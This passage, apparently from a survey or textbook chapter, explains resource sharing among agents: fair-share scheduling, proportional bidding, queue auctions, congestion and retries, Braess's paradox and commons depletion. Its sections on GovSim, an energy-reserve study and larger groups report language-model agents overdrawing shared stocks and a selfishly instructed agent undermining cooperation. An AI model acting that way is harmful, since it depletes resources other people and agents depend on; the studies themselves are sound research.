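| Rule | Alice's tasks | Bob's tasks | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves, whole tasks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 GB |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 GB |
| Market, divisible tasks | 4.09 | 1.64 | 9 | 18 GB |
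| Same market, if Bob claims to need 2 GB per task | 3.6 | 1.8 | 9 | 16.2 GB |

Both agents gain by moving from equal halves to the fair-share rule. After that, their interests conflict. The cluster can't run more than five whole tasks of these two kinds, so Alice can run a fourth only if Bob gives up one of his. If every task is worth 1 to its owner, the total is 5 either way. If Alice's tasks are worth 10 each and Bob's are worth 1, the total is 32 under the fair-share rule and 41 when Alice runs four tasks and Bob runs one. The rule doesn't depend on what the tasks are worth, so it can miss this gain.

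An economist might instead give each agent half of everything and let them trade at market prices. If the agents can run fractions of a task, this market uses the whole cluster. But Ghodsi and colleagues point out that Bob can gain by lying about what he needs. If he claims that each of his tasks takes 2 GB, his share of the CPUs rises from 55% to 60%, and he can run 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64. Alice loses about half a task, and the total falls from 5.73 tasks to 5.4 because Bob now holds memory he doesn't use. Under dominant resource fairness, he can't run more tasks by lying. If tasks are divisible, the rule also guarantees that each of *n* agents can run at least as many tasks as it could with its own 1/*n* of the cluster.

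The fear that users will manipulate a scheduler is realistic. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran useless loops to make the machines look busy.

### Paying for a share

A provider may not know how much computing time is worth to each agent. In 1997 Frank Kelly proposed a market for network capacity in which each user submits only one number, a bid. Every agent pays its bid and gets a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all the bids. If Alice bids 3 and Bob bids 1, she gets three quarters of the resource. An agent's payoff is

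*U*(share) − bid,

where *U* is the value of the share to that agent, in money.

The sum of the bids acts as the price of the whole resource. Kelly showed that if agents treat this price as fixed, they achieve the highest possible total value. Each buys until a little more of the resource would be worth exactly what it costs, so no transfer between agents could raise the total. Treating the price as fixed is reasonable for a small user among thousands, but a large user can see that raising its bid also raises the price.

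Consider *n* agents who each value the whole resource at *V* and value any fraction of it in proportion. If one agent bids *b* and the others bid *S* in total, its payoff is

*Vb*/(*b* + *S*) − *b*.

A small increase in *b* changes this payoff at the rate *VS*/(*b* + *S*)² − 1, which must be zero at the best bid. When all the agents bid the same amount, *S* = (*n* − 1)*b*, so

*V*(*n* − 1)*b*/(*nb*)² = 1, which gives *b* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

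With *V* = 2 and *n* = 2, each agent bids 0.5 and gets half of the resource. That half is worth 1 to the agent, so its payoff is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested language-model agents on this case in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*.

If both agents bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each, but each keeps 0.9. Their combined payoff rises from 1 to 1.8, while the provider's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The total for all three is 2 in both cases, so the lower bids only move money from the provider to the agents, unless nobody benefits from the payments.

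When agents value the resource differently, their bidding can lower the total even with the provider included. Suppose there is one unit of capacity. It is worth 1 per unit to Alice and 1/2 per unit to each of a great many small agents. The highest total is 1, if Alice gets everything. Let *B* be the sum of all the bids. For an agent that values capacity at *v* per unit and gets a share *d*, the condition for the best bid becomes

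*v*(1 − *d*) = *B*.

Each small agent's share is close to zero, so *B* is close to 1/2. Alice's condition is then 1 − *d* = 1/2, so she gets half the capacity and the small agents divide the other half. The total is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Alice could get more capacity by raising her bid, but she would pay more for what she already has. In equilibrium she bids 1/4 and gains 1/4. If she doubled her bid to 1/2, she would get two thirds of the capacity but gain only 1/6.

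Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that the equilibrium total is never less than three quarters of the best total, so this example is as bad as it gets. To see why the small agents' value of 1/2 does the most damage, call it *w*. The same calculation gives Alice a share of 1 − *w* and the small agents a share of *w*, so the total is

(1 − *w*) + *w*² = 1 − *w* + *w*²,

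which is lowest at *w* = 1/2. If *w* is 0.1, the small agents take only a tenth of the capacity. If *w* is 0.9, they take nine tenths but make nearly as good use of it as Alice would. In both cases, the total is 0.91. The number of small agents matters less, since ten of them with a value of 1/2 already bring the total down to about 0.76.

The proof requires at least two agents, and each agent's value must rise smoothly with its share and start at zero or above. Each extra unit must also add no more value than the one before, so the proof doesn't cover the earlier jobs that were worthless with less than 60 hours. Johari and Tsitsiklis extended the bound to agents that need several resources together, such as processors and memory, by making a small change to the rules. Under the original rules, if one resource has capacity to spare, some agent is always paying for more of it than it can use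 and would gain by bidding less. But if every agent cuts its bid to zero, none of them gets any of the resource. The new rules let an agent request an amount for free when nobody else is paying for that resource.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) also studies links whose cost rises with the traffic they carry. The total payoff is then the value users receive minus this cost, and proportional pricing can still maximize it if users take prices as given.

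### Bidding for a place in the queue

Most large model providers sell faster service in two or three fixed-price tiers. Harris and colleagues propose an auction in which each user bids the value of moving a request from the back of the queue to the front. They assume that the value of any place in between is proportional to its priority, so if the front is worth 6, a place at priority 2/3 is worth 4.

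Sorting the requests by bid would maximize the total on this measure but would separate requests that could share cached text. So the auction keeps requests with shared text together. The bids determine only which group goes first and the order of requests within each group.

Suppose four users each send one request. Three of the requests begin with the same long document and have bids of 6, 0 and 0. The fourth is unrelated and has a bid of 3. The four places in the queue have priorities of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

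| Order of bids | Keeps the group together? | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0, 0 | No | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 3, 6, 0, 0 | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 6, 0, 0, 3 | Yes | 6 + 0 = 6 |

The auction picks the second order because the unrelated request has the higher average bid, 3 against 2. Moving one group ahead of another gains the sum of the first group's bids times the number of requests in the second, and loses the sum of the second group's bids times the number of requests in the first. The gain is larger than the loss exactly when the first group has the higher average bid. If groups contain smaller groups, such as requests that share a document and some that also share a set of examples, the auction applies the same rule at each level.

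Harris and colleagues prove that the best order that keeps the groups together is worth at least half as much as the best order overall. If an order keeps the groups together, so does its reverse. Reversing turns each priority *x* into 1 − *x*, so the values of the two orders add up to the sum of all the bids, and one of them must be worth at least half that sum. No order can be worth more than the whole sum.

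Users might still exaggerate their bids to get ahead. To prevent this, each user pays the amount by which its bid lowers the other users' total value. In the example, if the user who bid 3 had bid 0, the group would have gone first and the user who bid 6 would have received 6 instead of 4. So the user who bid 3 pays 2 and gains 1. The user who bid 6 pays nothing, because that bid didn't delay the unrelated request.

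With these payments, a user's payoff equals the total value for everyone minus an amount that its bid can't affect. The user therefore does best by bidding truthfully, and when all users do, the auction maximizes the true total. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because only the users have private values here and the provider keeps the payments.

Truthful bidding is optimal for a single batch of requests, but an agent with a limited budget may run out of money if it bids its full value every time. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding program that lowers all of an agent's bids when the agent spends too fast and raises them when it spends too slowly. If every agent scales its bids down by the same factor, the order of the queue doesn't change. If one group of users bids their full values and another bids half, less valuable requests may go first, but the total payoff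 is still at least half of what truthful bids would achieve. In simulations, budget-limited bidding lowered the total payoff by about 10% on average.

In the main experiments, Harris and colleagues made up the users' values and assumed truthful bids. With values drawn independently and all 1,024 requests in one batch, the auction raised the total by 12% to 18.6% over an order that also grouped requests but ignored bids. The average wait for the first token hardly changed. In batches of 32, which contained few requests with shared text, the gain on one workload was only 1%. The gain reached 100% when the values weren't independent, for instance when a single group contained all the valuable requests.

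Sorting purely by bid gave an even higher total, and the auction's total was 19% to 22% below it. But these totals depend only on each request's place in the queue, not on how long the queue takes, and the places always add up to the same amount. The comparison therefore leaves out the time caching saves everyone, and it probably makes sorting by bid look better than it is. The comparison is fair for the short prompts that fit in the cache, where keeping groups together saved no time and lowered the total by about 20%.

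### When agents bid for the work

Agents may also compete to do a job rather than to get processors for their own jobs. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent values a prompt at the reward it expects minus the cost of the computing it would use.

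Only one agent wins each prompt, and the total payoff, including the platform's revenue, equals the winner's value, so the total depends on who wins. An agent that bid its full value would gain nothing by winning, so agents bid less. If Alice's agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 5, while Bob's values it at 6 and bids 5.5, Bob's agent wins and the total is 6 instead of 10. If both had bid half their value, Alice's agent would have won, and the low bids would only have reduced the platform's revenue.

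Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed in 2013 that the total at equilibrium in such an auction is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. If the agents' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%. Both results assume that agents never bid more than their value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the second guarantee still holds approximately when values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt. This could happen if models' values rise and fall together mainly because some prompts are harder than others.

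They also prove a stronger bound for markets with close competitors. Suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction *α* or more of the average highest value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and so the winner's value, at or above that level. The auction also achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* of whatever is available above it. As a fraction of the best total, the guarantee is therefore

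*α* + (1 − *α*)(1 − 1/*e*) = (1 − 1/*e*) + *α*/*e*.

If *α* is 1/2, this is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if competitors are sometimes missing. When agents reach 90% of the average highest value at least 90% of the time, two such agents leave the guarantee at 63%, but four raise it to about 74% and sixteen to about 84%. A platform can create competition by entering its own model and bidding that model's full value.

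Trivedi and colleagues simulated the market with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts whose answers had already been scored. They estimated each model's value from its accuracy on similar prompts, minus a cost that rose with its size. They then computed equilibrium bids, assuming that each agent knew its own value and the general type of prompt. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible total. It still achieved 98.8% when the agents chose the bids that lowered the total most, as long as those bids were nearly the best for themselves. Sending every prompt to the best single model achieved 78.1%, and choosing the best model for each type of prompt achieved 89.4%.

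The loss was larger when one strong model had only weak rivals. The auction lost 5.1% of the best total in a market of one strong general model and three weaker, more specialized ones, but only 0.8% in a similar market with two strong models and two weak ones. Both figures come from the version in which agents chose the more damaging bids.

These results depend on honest scoring of the answers and on bids computed by the researchers rather than chosen by language models. The simulation also treats each prompt separately, so an agent's costs don't rise when it wins many prompts at once. In practice, a winner with a full queue would have to add processors or make its users wait.

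## How does shared use destroy payoff?

Agents that share a resource can lower the total payoff by getting in each other's way (congestion) or by using up a stock that would otherwise have regrown (depletion). A depleted stock may stay empty even after the agents leave, whereas congestion ends when they do.

Sharing can save work, as batching does, but once a resource is busy, each user slows the others. Suppose an answer from an online service is worth 10 to an agent, minus 1 for every agent using the service. Then *n* agents get 10 − *n* each, and the total is

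*n*(10 − *n*).

The total payoff peaks at 25 with five agents. A sixth would gain 4 by joining but would lower the other five agents' payoffs by 1 each, so the total would fall to 24. Economists call an uncompensated effect on others an externality, and He and colleagues apply the term to congestion on shared AI services. If agents keep joining as long as they gain anything, nine will join, and the total will fall to 9.

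### Failed requests and retries

An overloaded service may also turn requests away, and the agents may then send them again. Suppose a server can do 100 units of work a minute. Answering a request takes 1 unit. Turning one away takes 0.2, because the server still has to read it and send an error message. If *n* requests arrive in a minute and *n* is above 100, the number *a* that the server answers satisfies

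*a* + 0.2(*n* − *a*) = 100, or *a* = 125 − *n*/4.

The server answers 100 requests if 100 arrive, 75 if 200 arrive and none if 500 arrive. If 110 new requests arrive every minute and agents resend each rejected request a minute later, the server answers 97.5 requests in the first minute, 79.5 in the fifth and about 17 in the tenth. From the eleventh minute on, it only rejects requests.

Lower demand may come too late to help. Even if new requests drop to 90 a minute from the sixth minute on, which is within the server's capacity, the number of resent requests keeps growing. If the agents had waited in line instead of resending, the server would have answered 100 requests a minute the whole time.

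Overload of this kind has already taken websites offline. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites crawlers, programs that download text from the web, that competed to collect AI training data from small code-hosting sites. They sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, as if under deliberate attack. A crawler can't collect anything from a site that is down, so the crawlers hurt each other as well as the sites' owners and visitors.

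### Coding agents on one account

On April 15, 2026, a group of researchers started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the same time on the same account. Three of them crashed when their connections failed, and each lost work that had used about 45,000 tokens. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe this incident in *HIVEMIND* and point out that the service could have handled all 11 agents one after another. They believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes, but they don't report trying it.

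Coding agents are especially vulnerable to such failures. An agent may make dozens of model calls in one session, each building on the last, so a single failed call near the end can waste all the earlier work.

Agyemang and colleagues built a scheduler called HiveMind, which sits between the agents and the service and limits how many requests are in progress at once. It raises this limit gradually while responses are fast and halves it when they slow down or fail, a rule borrowed from the way computers share the internet. It also tracks the service's rate limit and pauses agents before they reach it. HiveMind retries failed requests after a delay that roughly doubles with each failure, plus a random amount, so the agent sees only a slower response. It can also give each agent a token budget and put urgent tasks first.

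The researchers tested HiveMind on a simulated service with simulated agents. Each agent had to make a series of calls and stopped at the first error that reached it.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Calls that fail at random | Agents that finished without HiveMind | Agents that finished with HiveMind | Reduction in wasted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0% | 5 | 5 | none wasted |
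| 10 | 50 | 0% | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 20 | 50 | 0% | 0 | 18 | 94% |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 3 | 9 | 48% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 0 | 18 | 100% |
| 10, with spikes in response time | 60 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Without the HiveMind scheduler, five agents sharing a limit of 50 requests a minute finished five jobs, while ten agents under the same limit finished none. HiveMind recovered nearly all of the lost output without adding capacity, though the agents took longer because it spread out their requests.

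Agyemang and colleagues then switched off parts of HiveMind in the scenario with 11 agents. Seven agents died when it didn't retry failed requests, and nine died when it only limited the number of simultaneous requests. At most one agent died when any other single part was switched off. Differences of one or two agents probably mean little, since the complete HiveMind lost two agents in the main test of this scenario and none in the repeat.

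These results exaggerate what a shared scheduler adds, because the agents without HiveMind never retried. Agyemang and colleagues argue that separate retries would work badly because ten agents that hit the limit together would also retry together and hit it again. This is plausible, but they report no test of it. Some of the deaths also had nothing to do with congestion. In the 11-agent scenario, 13% of calls failed at random, regardless of load. An agent that needed ten successful calls in a row would have only about a 25% chance (0.87¹⁰) of getting through, even with the service to itself.

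In another test, ten agents ran against two real model servers on a local machine. No agent failed, with or without HiveMind, because these servers queue excess requests. So whether crowding destroys work or only delays it depends partly on what the service does with requests it can't handle yet.

### A shortcut that costs everyone

Congestion can waste payoff even if no request fails and every agent chooses sensibly. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, studied a well-known example in which 18 agents travel through a small road network.

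The agents choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which costs each agent 10 times the number of agents on it, and a wide road, which always costs each agent 210. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route, so each agent's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

Adding a free link lets agents use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. A narrow road costs at most 180, even with all 18 agents on it, which is always less than a wide road costs. Every agent therefore takes the link, and each one's total cost is 180 + 180 = 360. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every traveler worse off.

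The link would lower the total cost slightly, from 5,400 to 5,360, if two, three or four agents used it and the rest split as evenly as possible between the old routes. Instead the total rises to 6,480, because each agent that takes the link considers its own saving but not the cost it adds for everyone else on the narrow roads.

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o play each version for 40 rounds. They tried eight ways of describing the earlier rounds to the agents. Each description was either a full transcript or a short summary, included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and gave either the agent's payoff or its regret for each round.

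With the link in place, the average number of agents using it ranged from 4.7, when agents saw full transcripts with everyone's choices and the payoffs, to 17.7, when they saw summaries of their own choices and regrets. In the earlier experiment with people that Goodyear and colleagues copied, the average was 14.8.

Without the link, agents who saw transcripts tended to crowd onto one route, with only about 15% on the quieter one on average. When 3 agents take one route and 15 take the other, the average cost per agent is 340, compared with 300 for an even split. Among agents who saw summaries, about 40% took the quieter route, and a split of 7 and 11 has an average cost of only about 304.

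Summaries raised the total payoff in the network without the link, where agents did badly because they failed to spread out. They generally lowered it in the network with the link, where agents did better as a group when some of them overlooked the route with the best individual payoff. Making each agent better at pursuing its own payoff can therefore raise or lower the total, depending on the network.

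### How a stock regrows

If the 18 agents stop traveling, the roads are empty again at once. A renewable stock, such as a fishery, can suffer lasting damage. Let *S* be the current size of the stock, *K* the most it can reach, and *r* its growth rate when it is small. A standard model, called logistic growth, says that in each round the stock regrows by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

The stock regrows slowly when it is small, because it has little to grow from, and when it is nearly full, because it has little room to grow. Regrowth is proportional to *S* times (*K* − *S*). These two numbers always add up to *K*, so their product is largest when they are equal. Regrowth therefore peaks at half capacity, where the stock regrows by *rK*/4.

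Suppose *K* = 100, *r* = 0.4 and the stock starts at 50. At that level, it regrows by 10 per round. If the agents take a total of 10 per round, the stock stays at 50 and they can continue indefinitely.

If the agents together take 12 units a round, the stock falls by only 2 in the first round. But a smaller stock regrows more slowly, so the decline speeds up. The stock is down to 39.5 after five rounds, 24.1 after ten and 6.4 after thirteen. In the fourteenth round, only 8.8 units are left to take after regrowth. The agents get 13 × 12 + 8.8, or about 165 units in all, and nothing after that. Agents who take 10 a round pass that total in round 17.

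Taking exactly the peak amount leaves no margin for error. If an accident cuts the stock to 45, it regrows by only 9.9, and agents who keep taking 10 will slowly empty it. If they take 9, the stock recovers from any level above about 34.

Whether 10 a round is better than 12 also depends on how much the agents care about later rounds. Economists describe this with a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1. A payoff one round from now counts *γ* times as much as the same payoff today, one two rounds from now counts *γ*² times as much, and so on. A single owner of this stock would prefer taking 10 a round to 12 if *γ* is above about 0.88.

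Now suppose four agents share the stock and each takes 2.5 a round. If one starts taking 4.5 and the others don't react, the total is again 12. That agent keeps all the extra 2 while the stock lasts, but the other three bear most of the later loss. The agent would do better to stay at 2.5 only if *γ* is above about 0.94. Selfish agents can still avoid depleting a stock, but sharing it means they need more patience to do so.

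### Early experiments with a shared lake

The best-known test of language models on this problem is GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 tons a month forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. After each catch, the agents learn what everyone took and can discuss it. Equivalent versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

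Over a year, five careful agents could catch 600 tons, while agents who emptied the lake in the first month would get 100. Many of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested came close to emptying it that quickly. GPT-4o did best, keeping the stock alive for the full year in 53% of runs and getting 55% of the largest possible harvest.

Much of the trouble seems to have been poor foresight rather than greed. When the researchers asked the models how much to take without group discussion, even the best of them chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. In another test, they told each agent the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. On average, this made the stock last four months longer and raised each agent's harvest by 29 units. The warning included part of the calculation the agents needed, so the test can't separate the effect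 of better calculation from that of more concern for the group.

Discussion also reduced overuse. Among the four best-performing models, agents overused the stock by 22% more when they couldn't talk. But cooperation was fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents who had been cooperating, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent nearly halved.

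### Draining a shared energy reserve

In GovSim, a group can fail for many reasons, and the agents decide how much to demand from the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) fixed the demand and varied how fast the stock regrew, to see when depletion starts. It also calculated what patient and impatient agents would have done in the same position.

Four copies of one model act as households that both produce and use electricity. Each household has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can do without 3 kWh of that. Even if it stores its whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four together need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 kWh and regrows logistically.

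Each agent decides how much of its surplus to store or add to the reserve, how much flexible demand to switch off, and how much to request from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce the reserve's capacity.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. They explained that heavy use of the shared reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but they didn't ask the agents to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see each other's earlier choices, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

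The demand-to-regrowth ratio is the 11 kWh that the households need divided by the reserve's peak regrowth, *rK*/4. At a ratio of 0.8, peak regrowth exceeds the households' need. At 1.0 it equals that need, and at 1.1 and 1.2 it falls short of it. To vary the ratio, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the growth rate *r*, lowering it from 0.917 to 0.611.

The reserve gap measures depletion as the average fraction by which the reserve falls short of half its current capacity, the level where it regrows fastest. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below that level and would be 1 if it were empty every night. The table gives averages over ten runs.

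| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could regrow by as much as they needed, and ran it down once it couldn't. For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0.

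A small saving would have prevented this. At a ratio of 1.2, peak regrowth is 9.17 kWh, so the four households could have preserved the reserve by switching off about 2 of their 12 flexible kWh each night. In their later calculations, the researchers count each kWh switched off as a loss of 0.5 and each kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1. On this scale, the group loses about 1 a night by preserving the reserve. With an empty reserve, the group is short 11 kWh every night and loses at least 5.5.

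Over the first 12 rounds at this ratio, the agents' average requests were 1.04 times peak regrowth for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini. The agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. They bought between 93% and 99% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, so the agents who had overdrawn the reserve were the same ones who later paid for grid electricity.

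Losses by round 24 differed between models. By a rough calculation, preserving the reserve would have cost a group about 20 over the whole run. Gemini groups bought an average of 39.7 kWh from the grid and Grok groups 28.4, so both lost more than that, even without counting what they switched off. GPT groups bought only 16.8 kWh. Most of their loss would have come after the run ended, with an empty reserve that couldn't regrow without new contributions.

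### What patient agents would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to test whether the depletion was avoidable. In the planner benchmark, one decision-maker chooses a single policy for all four households to maximize the group's total payoff. In the open-access benchmark, each household maximizes only its own payoff, given what the others do. Both use the discount factor *γ*.

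At *γ* = 0.95, a payoff loses half its weight in about 14 rounds, and both the planner and the self-interested households preserve the reserve at every ratio in the table. At *γ* = 0.90, a payoff loses half its weight in about seven rounds. The planner still preserves the reserve, but the self-interested households run it down. Their reserve gap is 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2, close to the gaps for Grok's agents. The gaps for GPT and Gemini match those of self-interested households with *γ* between 0.90 and 0.92.

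So self-interest alone doesn't explain why the agents drained the reserve. Households that cared only about their own supply would have sustained it without communicating, if they had given enough weight to the future. As in the example of four agents who share a stock, selfish users need more patience than a planner does to sustain the resource.

This finding rests on an approximate calculation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues considered only policies in which a household contributes, switches off and requests the same fractions in every round. They accepted a solution as an equilibrium if their search found no change that would improve a household's payoff by more than about 5%. Wasteful equilibria may also exist at *γ* = 0.95, so patient, selfish agents can preserve the reserve but may not always do so.

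We also can't tell from the benchmarks why the models overdrew the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may behave as if they were impatient because they don't understand how the reserve regrows or because they fail to coordinate. An additional test suggests that impatience isn't the whole explanation. The researchers raised *r* to 0.9 and total demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Self-interested households with *γ* = 0.90 and a correct understanding of the reserve would have had a reserve gap of only 0.193, but the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717.

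If the problem is poor planning, more reasoning might fix it. With higher reasoning effort at the original ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was significant.

### Larger groups

Each agent has less reason to hold back as the group grows, because it bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Willis and colleagues studied this in a game where *n* agents share a stock *S* for 20 rounds. Each round, an agent takes either a restrained share, *S*/(2*n*), or an intensive one, *S*/*n*. The remaining stock then regrows logistically with *r* = 2. If every agent takes the restrained share of a full stock, half remains and the stock regrows completely. If every agent takes the intensive share in even one round, nothing is left to regrow.

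If only one agent takes the intensive share when the stock is full, it doubles its own harvest for that round, whatever the size of the group. The next round's stock is then 16% smaller in a group of four but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64, so in the larger group the agent's own later harvests barely shrink.

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each describe strategies in words and then turn them into short programs, because querying a model for every decision would have been expensive in groups of this size. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies when told to serve the group and 512 when told to serve itself.

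The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two kinds of instruction. Users sometimes compared payoffs with another user and were more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the total payoff was 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64, on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. The share of users with selfish instructions was 44% in the small groups and 81% in the large ones.

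Selfish instructions did little harm in the small groups. About 41% of users there had settled on Gemini with selfish instructions, yet the total payoff was still close to the maximum. In groups of four, any mix of Gemini's selfish and group-minded strategies achieved a good total. This agrees with the finding that self-interested agents can sustain a shared stock if they take the future into account.

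Large groups sometimes did poorly even when every agent used a strategy meant to serve the group. When all 64 agents used such strategies written by Gemini, they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over the worst total. Group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size, so some of the loss came from how Gemini's strategies worked, not from selfishness.

Large groups also did badly in a game with no stock to deplete, where each agent decides whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. The total fell from 65% in groups of four to 4% in groups of 64. All these figures depend on how users copy each other. Real users may stay with a familiar assistant or care about things other than payoff. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

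### Would deployed agents do the same?

Neither the households nor the strategies in large groups could communicate. In GovSim, discussion reduced overuse, so agents that one company runs and that can message each other may do better. Agents that belong to strangers may not be able to communicate. Willis and colleagues give the example of many people's assistants sharing a rate-limited service, anonymous to each other and affecting each other only through the delays they cause. Operators can also change the rules of access, for example with contracts or mediators, which none of these simulations allowed.

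Most of the models were also small. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 are cheaper versions of stronger models, and Willis and colleagues kept reasoning effort low to save money. In GovSim, the models that best understood how the stock would respond also sustained it longest, so stronger models may avoid the losses that come from bad planning. But however well it plans, an agent that cares only about its own payoff has little reason to hold back in a group of 64, and a stronger model may see this more clearly. Likewise, the agents in the road network did worse as a group when they became better at finding the best route.

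The largest doubt is whether the resources AI agents share behave like a stock that regrows logistically. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same failure could affect shared computing, emergency reserves and rate-limited services, but few of these regrow that way. Rate limits reset, and a processor that was busy all night works just as well the next morning. Overusing such resources causes congestion, as in the HiveMind tests, and capacity returns when demand falls.

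Unlike the simulated reserve, a real battery charges from solar panels about as fast when nearly empty as when half full, so households that drained it would be short of power for a night or two but could recover. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that they modeled a stock whose regrowth depends on its level, not a solar and battery system. Their results apply most directly where use reduces the source of future supply, as in a fishery or an investment fund.

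## When is the zero-sum model right, and when is it too optimistic?

The zero-sum model is exactly right when two agents, Alice and Bob, play a match that one must win and the other must lose. There are only two outcomes, so the probability that Alice wins fully describes any gamble between them. Alice prefers a higher probability and Bob a lower one, however much each cares about winning. The game is therefore strictly competitive, even without a common unit for their payoffs.

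A third outcome, such as a draw, can make the total payoff vary. In chess, a win is worth one point and a draw gives each player half a point, so the total is always one. But in most football leagues, a win is worth three points and a draw gives each team one. Two teams that play each other twice would therefore both rather win one match each, which gives them three points apiece, than draw both matches, which gives them two.

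Like places in a queue, places in a ranking fit the zero-sum model exactly if each place is worth the same to every agent. But with three or more agents, two can still help each other move up past a third one.

The zero-sum model is nearly right for a single indivisible slot that both agents value about equally. Suppose one GPU is free tonight, and it is worth 5.2 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Giving it to Bob instead of Alice lowers the total payoff by only 0.2. The loss is larger if the GPU sits idle while they argue, or if they use up resources competing for it. Even a chess match isn't strictly zero-sum if both programs pay for their computing time, because both would prefer to reach the same result with less calculation.

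### Assuming the worst

If Alice knows her own payoffs but not Bob's, she can act as if Bob wanted to minimize her payoff, as he would in a zero-sum game. In Share and Hoard, where each agent either pools its GPUs or keeps them, this means hoarding, which guarantees her a payoff of 2. The guarantee holds whether Bob is hostile, confused or broken. But it covers only the actions in the payoff table, so it won't protect her if Bob can also break into her machines.

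*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation between agents as its own research field. It argues that pure conflict is rare and occurs almost only between two players, because a third usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate. Even when two players rank outcomes in opposite order, one giving something up to benefit the other can create a common interest, as when Alice bought Bob's GPU-hours.

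In the simplest games, two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 such games in one classification, and the players have some common interest in all but 6. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, and only one of the second player's rankings exactly reverses the first's, so 1 game in 24 is pure conflict. With three actions each, there are nine outcomes, and the share drops to 1 in 362,880.

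These numbers describe possible games, not the games that agents actually play. People designed chess to be a pure conflict, and two agents may compete for the last free GPU every evening. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world, but they don't measure how rare it is.

In machine learning and reinforcement learning, 10–15% of citations to work on multiple agents went to papers about pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that zero-sum games attract researchers because they have a clear winner, which makes them exciting and makes progress easy to measure, and because stronger opponents give agents a natural series of harder lessons. None of these reasons implies that agents will often meet zero-sum games outside the laboratory.

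### What caution costs

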